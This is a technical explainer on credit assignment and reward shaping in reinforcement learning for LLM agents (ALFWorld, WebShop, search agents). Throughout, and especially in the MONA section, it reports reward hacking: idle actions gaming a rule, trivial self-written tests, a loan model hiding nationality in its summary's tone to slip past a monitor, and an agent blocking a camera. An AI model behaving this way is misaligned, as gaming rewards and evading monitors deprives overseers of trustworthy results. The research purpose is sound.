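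The last line of the log shows whether the episode succeeded, so the judge's scores could simply repeat the outcome. On ALFWorld they mostly don't, since the outcome explained 7% of the variation in the scores and the kind of step explained 39%. The question for WebShop includes an instruction to use the result, by treating the chosen product and options as right if the purchase matched the request. This helps the judge find the mistake in a failed episode, but with hindsight it may give a low score to a reasonable click on a product whose description turned out to be misleading.

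The paper's title claims more than tests on two benchmarks with one small agent can support. Each new environment also needs its own question, and the questions contain a good deal of human guidance. For example, the ALFWorld question lists going to an unsearched place as progress and returning to a searched one without a reason as no progress.

### A rule that rewards looking around

The question already describes what counts as useful, so a programmed rule might be enough. Fan and colleagues tried one that scored a step 0 if the action was invalid, had no effect or exactly repeated an earlier step, and 1 otherwise. They standardised these scores and added them to GRPO in the same way.

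After 60 updates, the agent trained with the rule solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms and 5.2% in new ones. The untrained model solved 7.6% and 4.8%. Plain GRPO reached 37.1% and 26.4%, and GRPO with the decision model reached 72.1% and 82.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps are very large.

The agent had found actions that satisfied the rule without helping with the task. Looking around, checking its inventory and examining an object all produce a result, so they score 1. About 38% of the untrained agent's steps had no effect or were invalid. If only those steps scored 0, the mean would be 0.62 and the standard deviation 0.49, so every other step would get a credit of about +0.8. Looking around would get as much credit as picking up the mug, and it is much easier. Validation success rose for the first ten updates, then fell as these idle actions became more common.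 The decision model gave idle actions an average score of 0.09, below the mean for all steps, and their share of the agent's steps fell from 23% to 3%.

### Searching scored higher than buying

The second failure came from the decision model's own scores. An untrained WebShop agent writes sensible searches but buys the wrong products. In the first iteration, searches scored 0.46 on average, purchases 0.08 and all steps together 0.20. If the trainer compares every step with the overall mean, searching gets positive credit and buying gets negative credit, so the agent learns to browse instead of buying. In a pilot run, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 over three iterations.

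The repair is to subtract the average score of the same kind of action in the group:

$$c_k=\frac{p_k-\mu_{\text{kind}(k)}}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

The following example uses the measured averages, an assumed standard deviation of 0.25 and two invented purchases, one better than usual and one worse.

| Step | Score | Credit against all steps | Credit against the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average search | 0.46 | +1.04 | 0 |
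| Average purchase | 0.08 | -0.48 | 0 |
| Better purchase | 0.18 | -0.08 | +0.40 |
| Worse purchase | 0.02 | -0.72 | -0.24 |

Even the better purchase gets negative credit with a single baseline. Separate baselines make the credits for purchases add up to zero, so the score no longer discourages buying in general, and the agent learns to prefer the better purchase to the worse one. Clicks that do nothing need special treatment because they would otherwise be compared only with one another. DM-PRM counts those on a product page as option choices, so they get lower credit than clicks that actually choose an option.

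The agent now has to learn when to search and when to buy from the outcome reward. If every attempt in a group fails, that reward provides no useful signal about the choice. The new baseline depends on the action, so it also changes the expected gradient. This is deliberate, and it removes part of what the agent would otherwise learn from the judge's scores.

A trainer can detect the problem before the first update by comparing the average scores of different kinds of action. If the actions needed to finish the task score below the overall mean, as buying did here, a single baseline will make the agent less likely to finish. Fan and colleagues also lowered the weight from 1 to 0.3 on WebShop because the agent delayed buying at the higher weight.

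### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

There is one form of added reward that can't create a new best policy. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell considered a bonus equal to the change in a potential $\Phi$, any fixed function that gives each state a number:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

The discounted bonuses over a whole trajectory add up to

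$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because the potentials in between cancel. If the potential of every final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This is the same for every trajectory from a given starting state, so the bonus changes neither the ranking of policies nor which one is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of bonus has this guarantee in every environment.

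Suppose a trainer gives the agent a reward of 0.5 each time it picks up the mug. With 50 turns, the agent could pick the mug up and put it down 25 times, for a total of 12.5. Finishing the task gives only 1. If holding the mug instead has a potential of 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1, the agent gains 0.5 by picking it up and loses 0.5 by putting it down, so the loop adds nothing. An agent that runs out of turns with the mug in its hand must also lose the 0.5, which is why the final potential has to be zero.

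The temporal-difference error has the same form, with the critic's prediction as the potential, but most step scores do not. A judge that approves ten searches gives ten positive scores, and nothing later cancels them. Standardising the scores within a group also makes them depend on the other rollouts. DM-PRM credits each action only with its own score, not the scores that follow, so an argument about trajectory totals does not apply to it. Fan and colleagues state that their credit is an auxiliary objective and can change the policy that training converges to.

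The guarantee also applies only to the best possible policy, and a training run of 150 updates may end far from that policy. If the outcome reward has a loophole, potential-based shaping preserves it.

### The worst step instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (2025) attacks the habit of adding step scores together. When people use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its worst step. Training usually maximises the sum of the scores instead, which rewards a model for producing many steps that look good. The paper's method, PURE, trains on the minimum:

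$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)\big]$$

A five-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has a sum of 3.7 and a minimum of 0.1. A three-step solution that scores 0.7 on every step has a sum of 2.1 and a minimum of 0.7. Training on the sum therefore favours the first solution despite its bad step, while training on the minimum favours the second. Using the minimum also removes the incentive to pad a solution with extra steps, because another high-scoring step can raise the sum but never the minimum.

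Using the minimum step score suits mathematics, where one false line can invalidate everything after it. The case is weaker for agents, because one harmless detour would determine the score for a whole shopping task. The minimum makes more sense for actions the agent can't undo, such as making a purchase or deleting a file. A mistaken low score also distorts a minimum more than a sum.

### MONA: approval without later outcomes

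The exploits described so far are single steps that score well but accomplish nothing. An agent can also prepare an exploit in one step and collect the reward in a later one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking and propose a training method that removes the incentive for it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits it only with its own reward:

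$$\text{ordinary: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\ge t}\gamma^{\,j-t}r_j\Big]\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: }\ r^I_t+r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is any immediate reward, and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans because the overseer looks ahead, but the overseer must judge each action without seeing how it turned out. If an early step sets up an exploit, that step gets no credit for the later reward, so training reinforces it only if it looked useful when the agent took it.

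Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments built to contain such an exploit. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to solve it. The model is rewarded for writing correct tests and for code that passes them, but not for tests that cover the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it received less reward during training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. This result held across ten runs per method.

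In the second task, a loan decision, the model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The experimenters made nationality predict the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. For the same finances, it described an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this, but changing the nationality on the application sharply reduced the model's accuracy. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. Each method had five runs.

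In the third, a simple grid world, the agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. An agent that plans far ahead blocks the camera with one box and pushes both in for a double reward, whereas an agent trained with MONA does not. The exploit became more common as the agent optimised over more steps. With noise added to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task at all.

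In a further experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with a measurement. A frozen copy of the model completed the decision, and its result became the approval. The exploit came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. The same problem could affect most of the methods described so far. Continuation pass rates, as in PROVER and VinePPO, are measurements of this kind, and they would credit the first step of an exploit because it does raise the expected reward. DM-PRM and TRIAGE also use the outcome, since DM-PRM shows it to the judge and TRIAGE keeps the outcome advantage. PRO-CUA comes closest to MONA because its judge scores each proposed action without seeing any result.

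MONA performs worse almost by definition, because it does not optimise the total reward. If that reward is accurate, the loss is real. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and an overseer would probably not have approved. They expected MONA to be worth using when outcome measurements are unreliable and a hidden failure would be serious, but in January 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

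Training also uses no outcome that could correct a mistaken overseer. An overseer that favored searching over buying, as the decision model did on WebShop, could train an agent that never buys anything. The overseer has to predict accurately how much a step will help, which is the same task that makes credit assignment hard.

MONA also does not stop an exploit that fits into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. It could also learn to write steps that persuade the overseer without being useful. Making the steps smaller helps only if the overseer can judge each one. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted model. A model that learned to plan ahead in other training may keep doing so, and MONA only avoids reinforcing that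 tendency further. The experiments can't settle this, because the two with language models have only two steps each and the longer one uses a simple grid.

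## Separating the finding of information from its use

An overseer who approves an action before seeing the result has to judge it by what the agent knew at the time. An outcome reward ignores what the agent knew. Suppose a question asks for the dynasty of the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174. The agent has to identify the king (Naratheinkha), then his father (Narathu), then the father's dynasty (Pagan). Any wrong answer earns 0, but the agent may have failed for quite different reasons:

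- **Decision error.** The agent knew enough and chose badly. Its searches returned all three facts, and it still named another dynasty.
- **Missing information.** The agent lacked a fact it could not get. No page in the search index names the father, so it guessed.
- **Exploration.** The agent rightly spent its last search looking for the father, but the search returned passages about other kings.

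Only the decision error deserves a penalty. If all eight attempts lack the father's name and two guess the correct answer, Pagan, by chance, GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six -0.58, although none had better grounds for its guess.

Exploration is harder to judge because a good search can return nothing. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of being right if it guesses now. A search would find the missing passage half the time, raising that chance to 90%, and otherwise leave it at 40%. Searching first therefore succeeds 65% of the time overall, which is better than guessing. But a measure that compares the chance of success before and after the search gives an empty search -0.25, because the chance falls from 65% to 40%, and gives a search that finds the passage +0.25.

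These credits cancel over many questions, but often not within one group. All eight attempts have the same question and index, so if the passage isn't in the index, no attempt can find it. On that question, guessing immediately works as well as searching and takes fewer turns. The agent has to learn from other questions, where a similar search succeeds, that searching is worthwhile.

### Rewarding retrieved evidence

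A trainer can measure the finding of information separately from its use if the facts needed for each question are known in advance. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 14,000 such questions by joining facts from Wikidata, a public database, and linking each fact to a Wikipedia passage. Each question comes with its subquestions, their answers, the supporting passages, and a record of which subquestions depend on others.

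They compared three ways to score what an agent has retrieved. Evidence coverage is the share of subquestions whose supporting passages have all appeared in the search results:

$$\phi_{\text{Cov}}(t)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}c_v(D_{\le t})$$

Here $V$ is the set of subquestions, $D_{\le t}$ is everything retrieved up to search $t$, and $c_v$ is 1 if $D_{\le t}$ includes all the passages for subquestion $v$ and 0 otherwise. Coverage with dependencies counts a subquestion only if the agent has also found the evidence for every subquestion it depends on. Answer match does not use the subquestions and is 1 as soon as any retrieved document contains the final answer.

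A search earns the amount by which it raises the score above its previous maximum:

$$e_t=\max\Big(0,\ \phi(t)-\max_{0\le u<t}\phi(u)\Big),\qquad \phi(0)=0$$

Retrieving the same passage again therefore earns nothing. Suppose a question is a chain in which C depends on B and B depends on A. The agent finds A and C with its first search, nothing new with its second and B with its third. If the passage for C names the answer, the searches earn:

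| Search | New evidence | Coverage | Coverage with dependencies | Answer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Both coverage measures end at 1, but they divide the credit differently. The dependency rule withholds the credit for C until a search finds B, then gives it to that search. One agent's first search on the Burma question produced this pattern, returning passages about Naratheinkha's reign and Narathu's dynasty but none establishing that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father.

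Each measure can reward a search that adds little. An agent could put a guessed answer in its query and get a match from an unrelated page. Coverage is harder to game, but it rewards retrieving the annotated passages whether or not the agent needs them. In one example, the first relevant passage already named the answer, Caltech, but covered only one of two subquestions. Another search found a second passage that also named Caltech and raised coverage from 0.5 to 1.

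### A bonus for the attempt or credit for the query

Huang and colleagues tried each measure in two forms. The scalar form adds a bonus to the reward for the whole trajectory:

$$R_i=r_i+0.25\sum_t e_{i,t}$$

The outcome reward $r_i$ is the answer's F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO then standardises $R_i$ and applies the result to every token. Like the merged rewards that Zeng and colleagues tested, this can reinforce a wrong answer that followed a good search. When all the answers in a group score 0, the small weight of 0.25 on coverage does little to prevent this, because standardising rescales the differences in coverage to the same size whatever the weight.

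The local form keeps the outcome advantage and adds credit only to the words of the search query:

$$A_{i,k}=A_i^{\text{out}}+0.5\,\frac{L_{i,t}}{|Q_{i,t}|}\,\ell_{i,t}\qquad\text{for each token }k\text{ in query }t$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the search's increment, standardised against those of searches at the same point in other attempts at the same question (second search against second search, for example). The query has $|Q_{i,t}|$ tokens and the whole tool call has $L_{i,t}$, so the fraction spreads the call's total credit over the query tokens alone.

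Comparing searches by their position in each attempt can be unfair to an agent that did well early on. Suppose one of five attempts finds A and C with its first search, then fails to find the difficult fact B with its second. The other four find A with their first search and C with their second. On the second search, the increments are 0 for the first agent and 1/3 for the others. The standardised credits are -1.79 and +0.45, although all five agents now have the same amount of evidence and the first may have made the more useful search.

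Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five rollouts per question and at most four turns each. They tested it on 3,197 questions from seven standard question sets. Training on outcomes alone gave an average F1 of 51.25 on a scale of 0 to 100. The other conditions gave:

| Evidence measure | Bonus on the trajectory | Credit on the query | Credit on the query, shuffled |
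|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 | – |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |

Local coverage credit did best, scoring 3.09 points above outcome-only training. The gain was 4.81 points on questions that need several facts and 1.23 on simpler ones.

The last column shows the shuffled-credit control, which keeps the same credits but assigns them at random among the attempts' searches at the same point. Shuffling removed about two-thirds of the coverage gain and pushed answer match below outcome-only training, so arbitrary extra signal on search queries does not explain the full gain. The control probably understates the value of correct matching, because a random shuffle leaves one credit in its original place on average, which is at least a fifth of the five or fewer credits being shuffled.

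The comparison between coverage with and without dependencies is less clear. Huang and colleagues checked 7,680 training trajectories, and the two measures differed at some point in only 310 of them (4%). A 1.38-point gap seems large for such a rare difference, so some of it may be variation between training runs. The 3.09-point gain is more than twice as large, but a second run would make it much more convincing, especially since the same seven question sets guided some development choices.

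Retrieval credit also helped groups that already had an outcome signal. Huang and colleagues got an F1 of 52.07 when they applied coverage credit only to groups in which all the answers had equal scores, and 54.02 when they applied it only to the other groups, which was nearly as high as with all groups.

Local credit assigned to a query does not reach the reasoning that led to it. *RICE-PO* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating several alternative lines of reasoning and queries from the same history and scoring what each query retrieves. The reasoning shares the query's credit only if different reasoning leads to queries of clearly different quality and later searches do not overturn those differences. This avoids crediting poor reasoning for a success that came from a later recovery.

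### Did the agent find more or use it better?

Huang and colleagues also tested the outcome-only model and the model with local coverage credit on 1,200 annotated questions held out from training. Mean coverage was 27.51% for the outcome-only model and 31.97% with local coverage credit, while searches per question rose only slightly, from 2.45 to 2.55. The number of questions for which the model found no evidence fell from 616 to 551, and the number with full coverage rose from 142 to 167.

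Huang and colleagues then grouped the questions by final coverage and compared answer quality within each group. At equal coverage, the two models' F1 scores were similar. The researchers take this to suggest that the training mainly helped the agent find information and did less to help it use that information. This is plausible, since the training assigned credit only to search queries.

But the comparison can't establish it, because training changes coverage and so changes which questions are in each group, as they acknowledge. Suppose the outcome-only model reaches full coverage on 100 easy questions and answers 80% of them correctly. The new model reaches full coverage on the same 100 and on 50 harder ones. It answers 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones correctly, which makes 120 out of 150, again 80%. Its use of evidence has improved by ten points on the easy questions,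 but its score at full coverage hasn't changed. Equal scores could also hide a decline if the newly covered questions were easier than the old ones.

Restricting the comparison to questions that both models covered equally would help, but it would leave out the questions on which training made a difference. Two models with the same coverage may also have read different passages and different amounts of irrelevant text.

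### The crossed test

A stronger test has each policy answer from the other's retrieved passages. The trainer runs both policies on the same questions, saves the passages each one retrieved, and then asks both to answer from each set without searching again. This gives four scores, for example:

| Passages retrieved by | Old policy answers | New policy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 40% | 41% |
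| New policy | 46% | 47% |

In this invented example, using the new policy's passages adds six points regardless of which policy answers, while using the new policy to answer adds one point regardless of which policy retrieved the passages. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding information. If the 41% and 46% were swapped, most of it would come from using information. In other cases the two gains may not simply add, because a policy may answer best from the kind of passages it usually retrieves.

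All four cells use the same questions, so the test avoids the problem with comparing at equal coverage. The trainer should pass on only the passages, because the first policy's reasoning may already contain the answer. Both policies should also use this format when answering from their own passages, so that a change of prompt isn't mistaken for a change of skill. A fifth condition with no passages would show how much each policy answers from memory.

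Even then, the test only separates searching from final answering, because searching also requires using information. To search for Naratheinkha's father, the agent first has to read a passage and understand that Naratheinkha is the king in question. A policy that gets better at reading will also write better queries, and that improvement will show up in the crossed test as better finding.

The nearest published precedent is *ICA* (Pang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which had a model answer from only a selected part of the evidence in a trajectory. The model was right 71.0% of the time with the items the method scored highest, 58.2% with a random selection of the same size, and 50.2% with the lowest-scored items. This holds the answering model fixed and varies the evidence, which is half of the crossed test. It shows that the scores pick out useful evidence, though they come partly from knowing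 which attempts succeeded. Since the model was right half the time even with the lowest-scored items, either it knew many of the answers or the evidence was highly redundant.

### Crediting the step that first found a source

Agents that research difficult questions on the live web often cite the pages behind their answers, and a trainer can trace each citation back to the step that first found the page. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.1 to check whether each cited page supports an entity or relation the question requires. Each supported entity or relation carries a credit of 0.03, divided among the pages that support it. Each page's share goes to the step where the page first appeared, up to 0.10 per step.

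The credit $c$ then scales the GRPO advantage:

$$A'=A\,\big(1+\operatorname{sign}(A)\,c\big)$$

At the maximum credit, an advantage of +1.73 becomes +1.90 and one of -0.58 becomes -0.52. A useful search in a failed attempt is therefore penalised slightly less but never rewarded. If all attempts in a group fail, the advantage is zero and so is the credit. This makes STAMP hard to exploit, since an agent can't gain by collecting evidence without ever answering. It also means STAMP can't help with these groups, where outcome rewards are least informative.

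With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, STAMP raised GRPO's accuracy from 18.9% to 20.9% on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Accuracy rose from 30.8% to 36.3% on a Chinese version and from 70% to 73% on a third set, xbench-DS. The sensitivity tests raise some doubt about these gains. As the limit per step approaches zero, STAMP becomes plain GRPO, so a limit of 0.05 should give results between GRPO's and those above. Instead it gave 17.9% and 29.1% on the two BrowseComp sets, below GRPO on both. A limit of 0.15 was even worse. Small changes in the update probably don't cause differences this large, so chance variation between runs may be as large as some of the gains.

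The check on the evidence has to be good. When Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with a search for matching words, accuracy fell to 15.6%, 26.6% and 65.0%, below GRPO on all three sets. An agent could also learn to write broad queries that return many pages, because credit goes to the search that listed a page, not to the step that opened and read it. The limit per step reduces this incentive.

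### Comparing agents that know the same things

*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the unfair comparison between searches made with different evidence already gathered. Each training question comes with a list of claims the agent should establish. A judge finds the turn at which the search results first support each claim, and that turn receives the claim's share of the total reward. A turn's return also includes rewards from later turns, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per turn.

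EG-GRPO then compares each turn with turns from other attempts that had already established the same claims. Luo and colleagues describe such turns as sharing a knowledge state. GiGPO makes a similar comparison, but it groups turns by a shared room or web page instead of shared evidence. If too few turns match exactly, EG-GRPO compares the turn with those that had established the same number of claims, and if there are too few of those, with all turns for the question. It adds the resulting advantage, weighted by 0.5, to GRPO's.

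The table gives average accuracy over five sets of web research questions, all from Luo and colleagues' own runs.

| Method | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| GiGPO | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| STAMP | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| EG-GRPO | 32.3% | 34.3% |

GiGPO did worse than GRPO with the smaller model, which fits the difficulty of matching states in free text. But most of EG-GRPO's lead seems to come from rewarding evidence at all, and little of it from the knowledge states. When Luo and colleagues dropped those states and compared all turns for a question, the 4-billion-parameter model still averaged 31.6%. Using only exact matches gave 30.1%.

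Raising the weight on the evidence reward from 0 to 0.5 increased average accuracy from 27.3% to 32.3%, but at a weight of 1 accuracy fell back to 29.7%. An agent can earn this reward by establishing claims that don't help it answer the question. For example, one question's list of claims includes the 2012 release of the film *Lincoln*. Many models already know this date, but the agent gets credit only if it retrieves a page that states it. In a sample of attempts made before this training, median coverage of the listed claims was only 42% among correct attempts, so many of the claims were not strictly necessary.

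The judge agreed with human annotators on 91% of claims, but the check covered only 67 claims from ten trajectories.

### Evidence that goes with success

Lists of required facts exist mainly for synthetic questions. ICA, the method of Pang and colleagues, needs no such list. It compares the success rate of the attempts that retrieved an item $e$, such as a web page, with that of the attempts that did not:

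$$\Delta_e=P(\text{success}\mid e\text{ retrieved})-P(\text{success}\mid e\text{ not retrieved})$$

ICA ranks the items by this difference and selects those in roughly the top tenth whose difference is positive. A search or page visit gets a reward of 1 if it returned at least one selected item and 0 otherwise. The final answer gets only the outcome reward, so ICA separates credit for finding from credit for answering more completely than the other methods here.

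The difference in success rates measures an association, which can be misleading in a small group. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Both successful attempts and one failed attempt read the page with the key fact, so that page gets $2/3-0=0.67$. One successful attempt also opened an irrelevant page that no other attempt opened, and that page ranks higher, with $1-1/7=0.86$. Using the ranking instead of the exact difference doesn't solve this. ICA also gives no credit to any search when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail.

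ICA also tries to protect exploration by penalising a failed answer less after a longer attempt. The reward for a failure is

$$-1+\sqrt{\frac{|\tau|}{L_{\max}}}$$

where $|\tau|$ is the number of tokens used and $L_{\max}$ is the most the model can handle. A failure that uses a quarter of the limit scores -0.5, and one that uses all of it scores 0. The formula does not distinguish a thorough search from a long and aimless one, so an agent that expects to fail can reduce its penalty by carrying on.

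With an 8-billion-parameter model that reads web pages as images, ICA scored 69.9% on the GAIA benchmark's 103 text-only questions, compared with 60.2% for GSPO, a relative of GRPO. ICA changed the reward for failed answers as well as the credit for searches, so the evidence scores may not explain the whole gain.

### The rising probability of the right answer

A trainer who has only the final answer can measure how much each search helps the model predict it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), insert the correct answer after each turn and compute its average log-probability per token:

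$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q,o_{\le t})=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid q,o_{\le t},a_{<j})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_{\le t}$ is the trajectory up to turn $t$, and $a_1,\dots,a_L$ are the tokens of the correct answer. The turn's reward is the increase:

$$r_t=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q,o_{\le t})-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q,o_{\le t-1})$$

IGPO standardises these rewards and the outcome rewards separately within the group. Each turn's tokens then receive the discounted sum of that turn's reward and all later rewards, including the outcome. The extra computation is small because the model can score the answer after every turn in a single pass.

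The logarithm gives a lot of weight to changes in small probabilities. A search that raises the answer's probability per token from 1% to 10% earns a reward of 2.30, while one that raises it from 10% to 80% earns 2.08. The first search earns more even though the second probably changes what the agent answers.

The trajectory $o_{\le t}$ includes the agent's own reasoning as well as the search results. If the agent writes down a correct guess before it has found any evidence, the probability of the right answer rises and the turn earns a reward, so the method rewards guessing as well as finding information. An informative search can also lose credit. If the agent believes the right answer because of an unreliable page, a search that shows that the page is unreliable will lower the answer's probability.

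*CIGPO* (2026), a related method, gives some evidence that the measure tracks something useful. Over 3,972 trajectories, the total gain averaged 4.06 for correct answers and 2.10 for wrong ones. It averaged 2.97 for answers in an invalid format, so some of those attempts seem to have found useful evidence and then lost the reward at the last step. But the paper warns that easier questions could produce both larger gains and more correct answers. Zhang also cautions against treating information gain and causal contribution as the same quantity.

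Two other methods measure the gain differently. *TIPS* uses the answer's likelihood under a separate teacher model. Its reward is potential-based, which leaves the best policy unchanged. IGPO does not guarantee this because it standardises the gains and does not subtract the potential of the final state. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* groups the model's possible outputs by meaning, so the measure depends less on exact wording.

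Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, apply the same idea to the game of 20 Questions. The agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. If $b_t$ is the probability it gives to the right word after turn $t$, the turn earns

$$0.1\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}\Big)$$

in addition to the outcome reward and penalties for repetition and extra turns. Over eight games per word, a 1.7-billion-parameter model found the word in 24.8% of games, compared with 16.5% after training with trajectory-level GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 33.7%, compared with 24.4%.

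Replacing negative changes with zero made training more stable, but it opens the same loophole as rewarding the agent each time it picks up the mug. If the probability rises, falls and rises again, the agent is rewarded for both rises. In IGPO, the fall would cancel one of the rises, apart from discounting. The penalties and the small weight of 0.1 limit this problem. Training collapsed at weights of 0.5 and above.

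### Searches that return nothing

In 20 Questions, a "no" can be as useful as a "yes". Suppose 16 words are equally likely. A question that splits them in half doubles the right word's probability whatever the reply, for a gain of $\log 2=0.69$. Guessing one word gains 2.77 if right and only 0.06 if wrong, for an average of 0.23. Halving the list is the better choice and has the higher average gain. But all the games in a group have the same secret word, so within the group a lucky guess gets far more credit than a good question.

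Most searches for evidence don't have this symmetry. Suppose an agent looks for the king's father on the most likely page, finds nothing, and therefore tries a page about the royal family, which names him. The first search was reasonable and helped the agent move on, but the methods credit it very differently:

| Method | Credit for the empty search |
|---|---|
| Local coverage credit | Negative if other attempts found evidence at that point, otherwise none |
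| STAMP | No adjustment, so it keeps the attempt's GRPO advantage |
| EG-GRPO | No immediate reward, but a share of the reward for the later discovery |
| ICA | Below average, unless it returned a page that went with success |
| IGPO | A gain if the model treats the absence as evidence, plus a share of later gains |
| Belief change | The same kind of gain, but no share of later ones |

EG-GRPO and IGPO can reward the empty search because they pass later rewards back to earlier turns. They can also reward a pointless search that happens to come before a discovery. With EG-GRPO's discount of 0.95, a wasted turn just before the discovery gets 95% of the later reward, before the comparison with other attempts.

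*InfoPO* instead credits a turn if the reply measurably changes what the agent does next. This would credit a search whose empty result leads the agent to a better page, but also one whose misleading result leads it to a worse page, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that the search was useful.

To credit the decision to search, a trainer has to average over many cases that look alike to the agent at that point, as with opening the microwave. Here the cases are questions that differ in what the index contains about them.

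## Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Any of these step credits can be wrong, and long training on a wrong credit can teach an agent to exploit it. Many trainers therefore keep the KL penalty, which charges the agent for moving away from a reference policy. In its general form, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

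where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The environment's probabilities drop out, as they do in the policy gradient, so only the tokens the agent writes count towards the penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list three problems it is meant to limit: drift in the model's language, over-optimisation of the reward, and loss of earlier abilities.

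The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*:

$$\pi^*(\tau)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,\exp\!\big(R(\tau)/\beta\big)$$

With the penalty, the best policy keeps the relative probability that the reference gives to two attempts with the same reward. If the reference takes one route to the mug three times as often as another, and both succeed, the best policy does the same. Without the penalty, any mixture of the two routes is equally good, and training may settle on one.

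How well the penalty protects against a flawed reward depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the reference solves a task honestly in 25% of attempts, for a reward of 1, and finds an exploit once in a million attempts, for a reward of 2. The best policy uses the exploit in about 8% of attempts with $\beta=0.1$, and in more than 99.9% with $\beta=0.05$. A training run may stop long before it reaches either policy. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the scale of the reward, so the same $\beta$ can constrain the policy tightly in one set-up and loosely in another.

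### Clipping limits one update

Clipping compares the new policy with the one that produced the current batch. The next batch comes from the updated policy, which becomes the new point of comparison. If an action's probability rises by 20% in each update, it goes from 1% to 95% in 25 updates without exceeding the usual limit. Even within one update the limit is loose, because training on other tokens can still change a clipped token's probability.

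Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, describe a search agent that collapsed despite clipping. While the trainer is still working through a batch, failed attempts that contain similar words can lower the probability of a good query from a successful attempt. GRPO multiplies the successful attempt's update by the probability ratio, so once the ratio has fallen to 0.1, the update that would restore the query's probability is only a tenth as strong. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because for a token with a positive advantage it limits only increases in the ratio.

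Their remedy adds a selective term that raises the probability of such tokens when it has fallen since they were sampled. With 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and up to five searches per question, a plain KL term against the previous policy raised the average score on seven question sets from 0.388 to about 0.40. Their best model, which used the selective term, reached 0.442. The paper's headline gain of 10.6 points is over a published Search-R1 score of 0.336, and the gain over the GRPO run in its own ablation is 5.4 points.

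This penalty keeps the agent from drifting too far during several updates on one batch, but the reference model changes as the agent trains, so the penalty doesn't limit the total distance either. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also used a penalty against the policy that produced the rollouts. Removing it made GRPO collapse when the only reward came at the end, but those models were trained from scratch and had no earlier abilities to protect.

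### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible trajectory, so trainers estimate the divergence from the tokens the agent happened to write. With $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, the common estimators are

$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u$$

In the earlier example, the reference gives two actions 50% each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%. The true divergence is 0.37. $k_1$ is 0.59 if the agent takes the first action and -1.61 if it takes the second. Averaged with the trained policy's probabilities, these values equal the true divergence, but a single sample can be negative, which a divergence never is. Neither $k_2$ nor $k_3$ is ever negative, and $k_3$ also has the right average.

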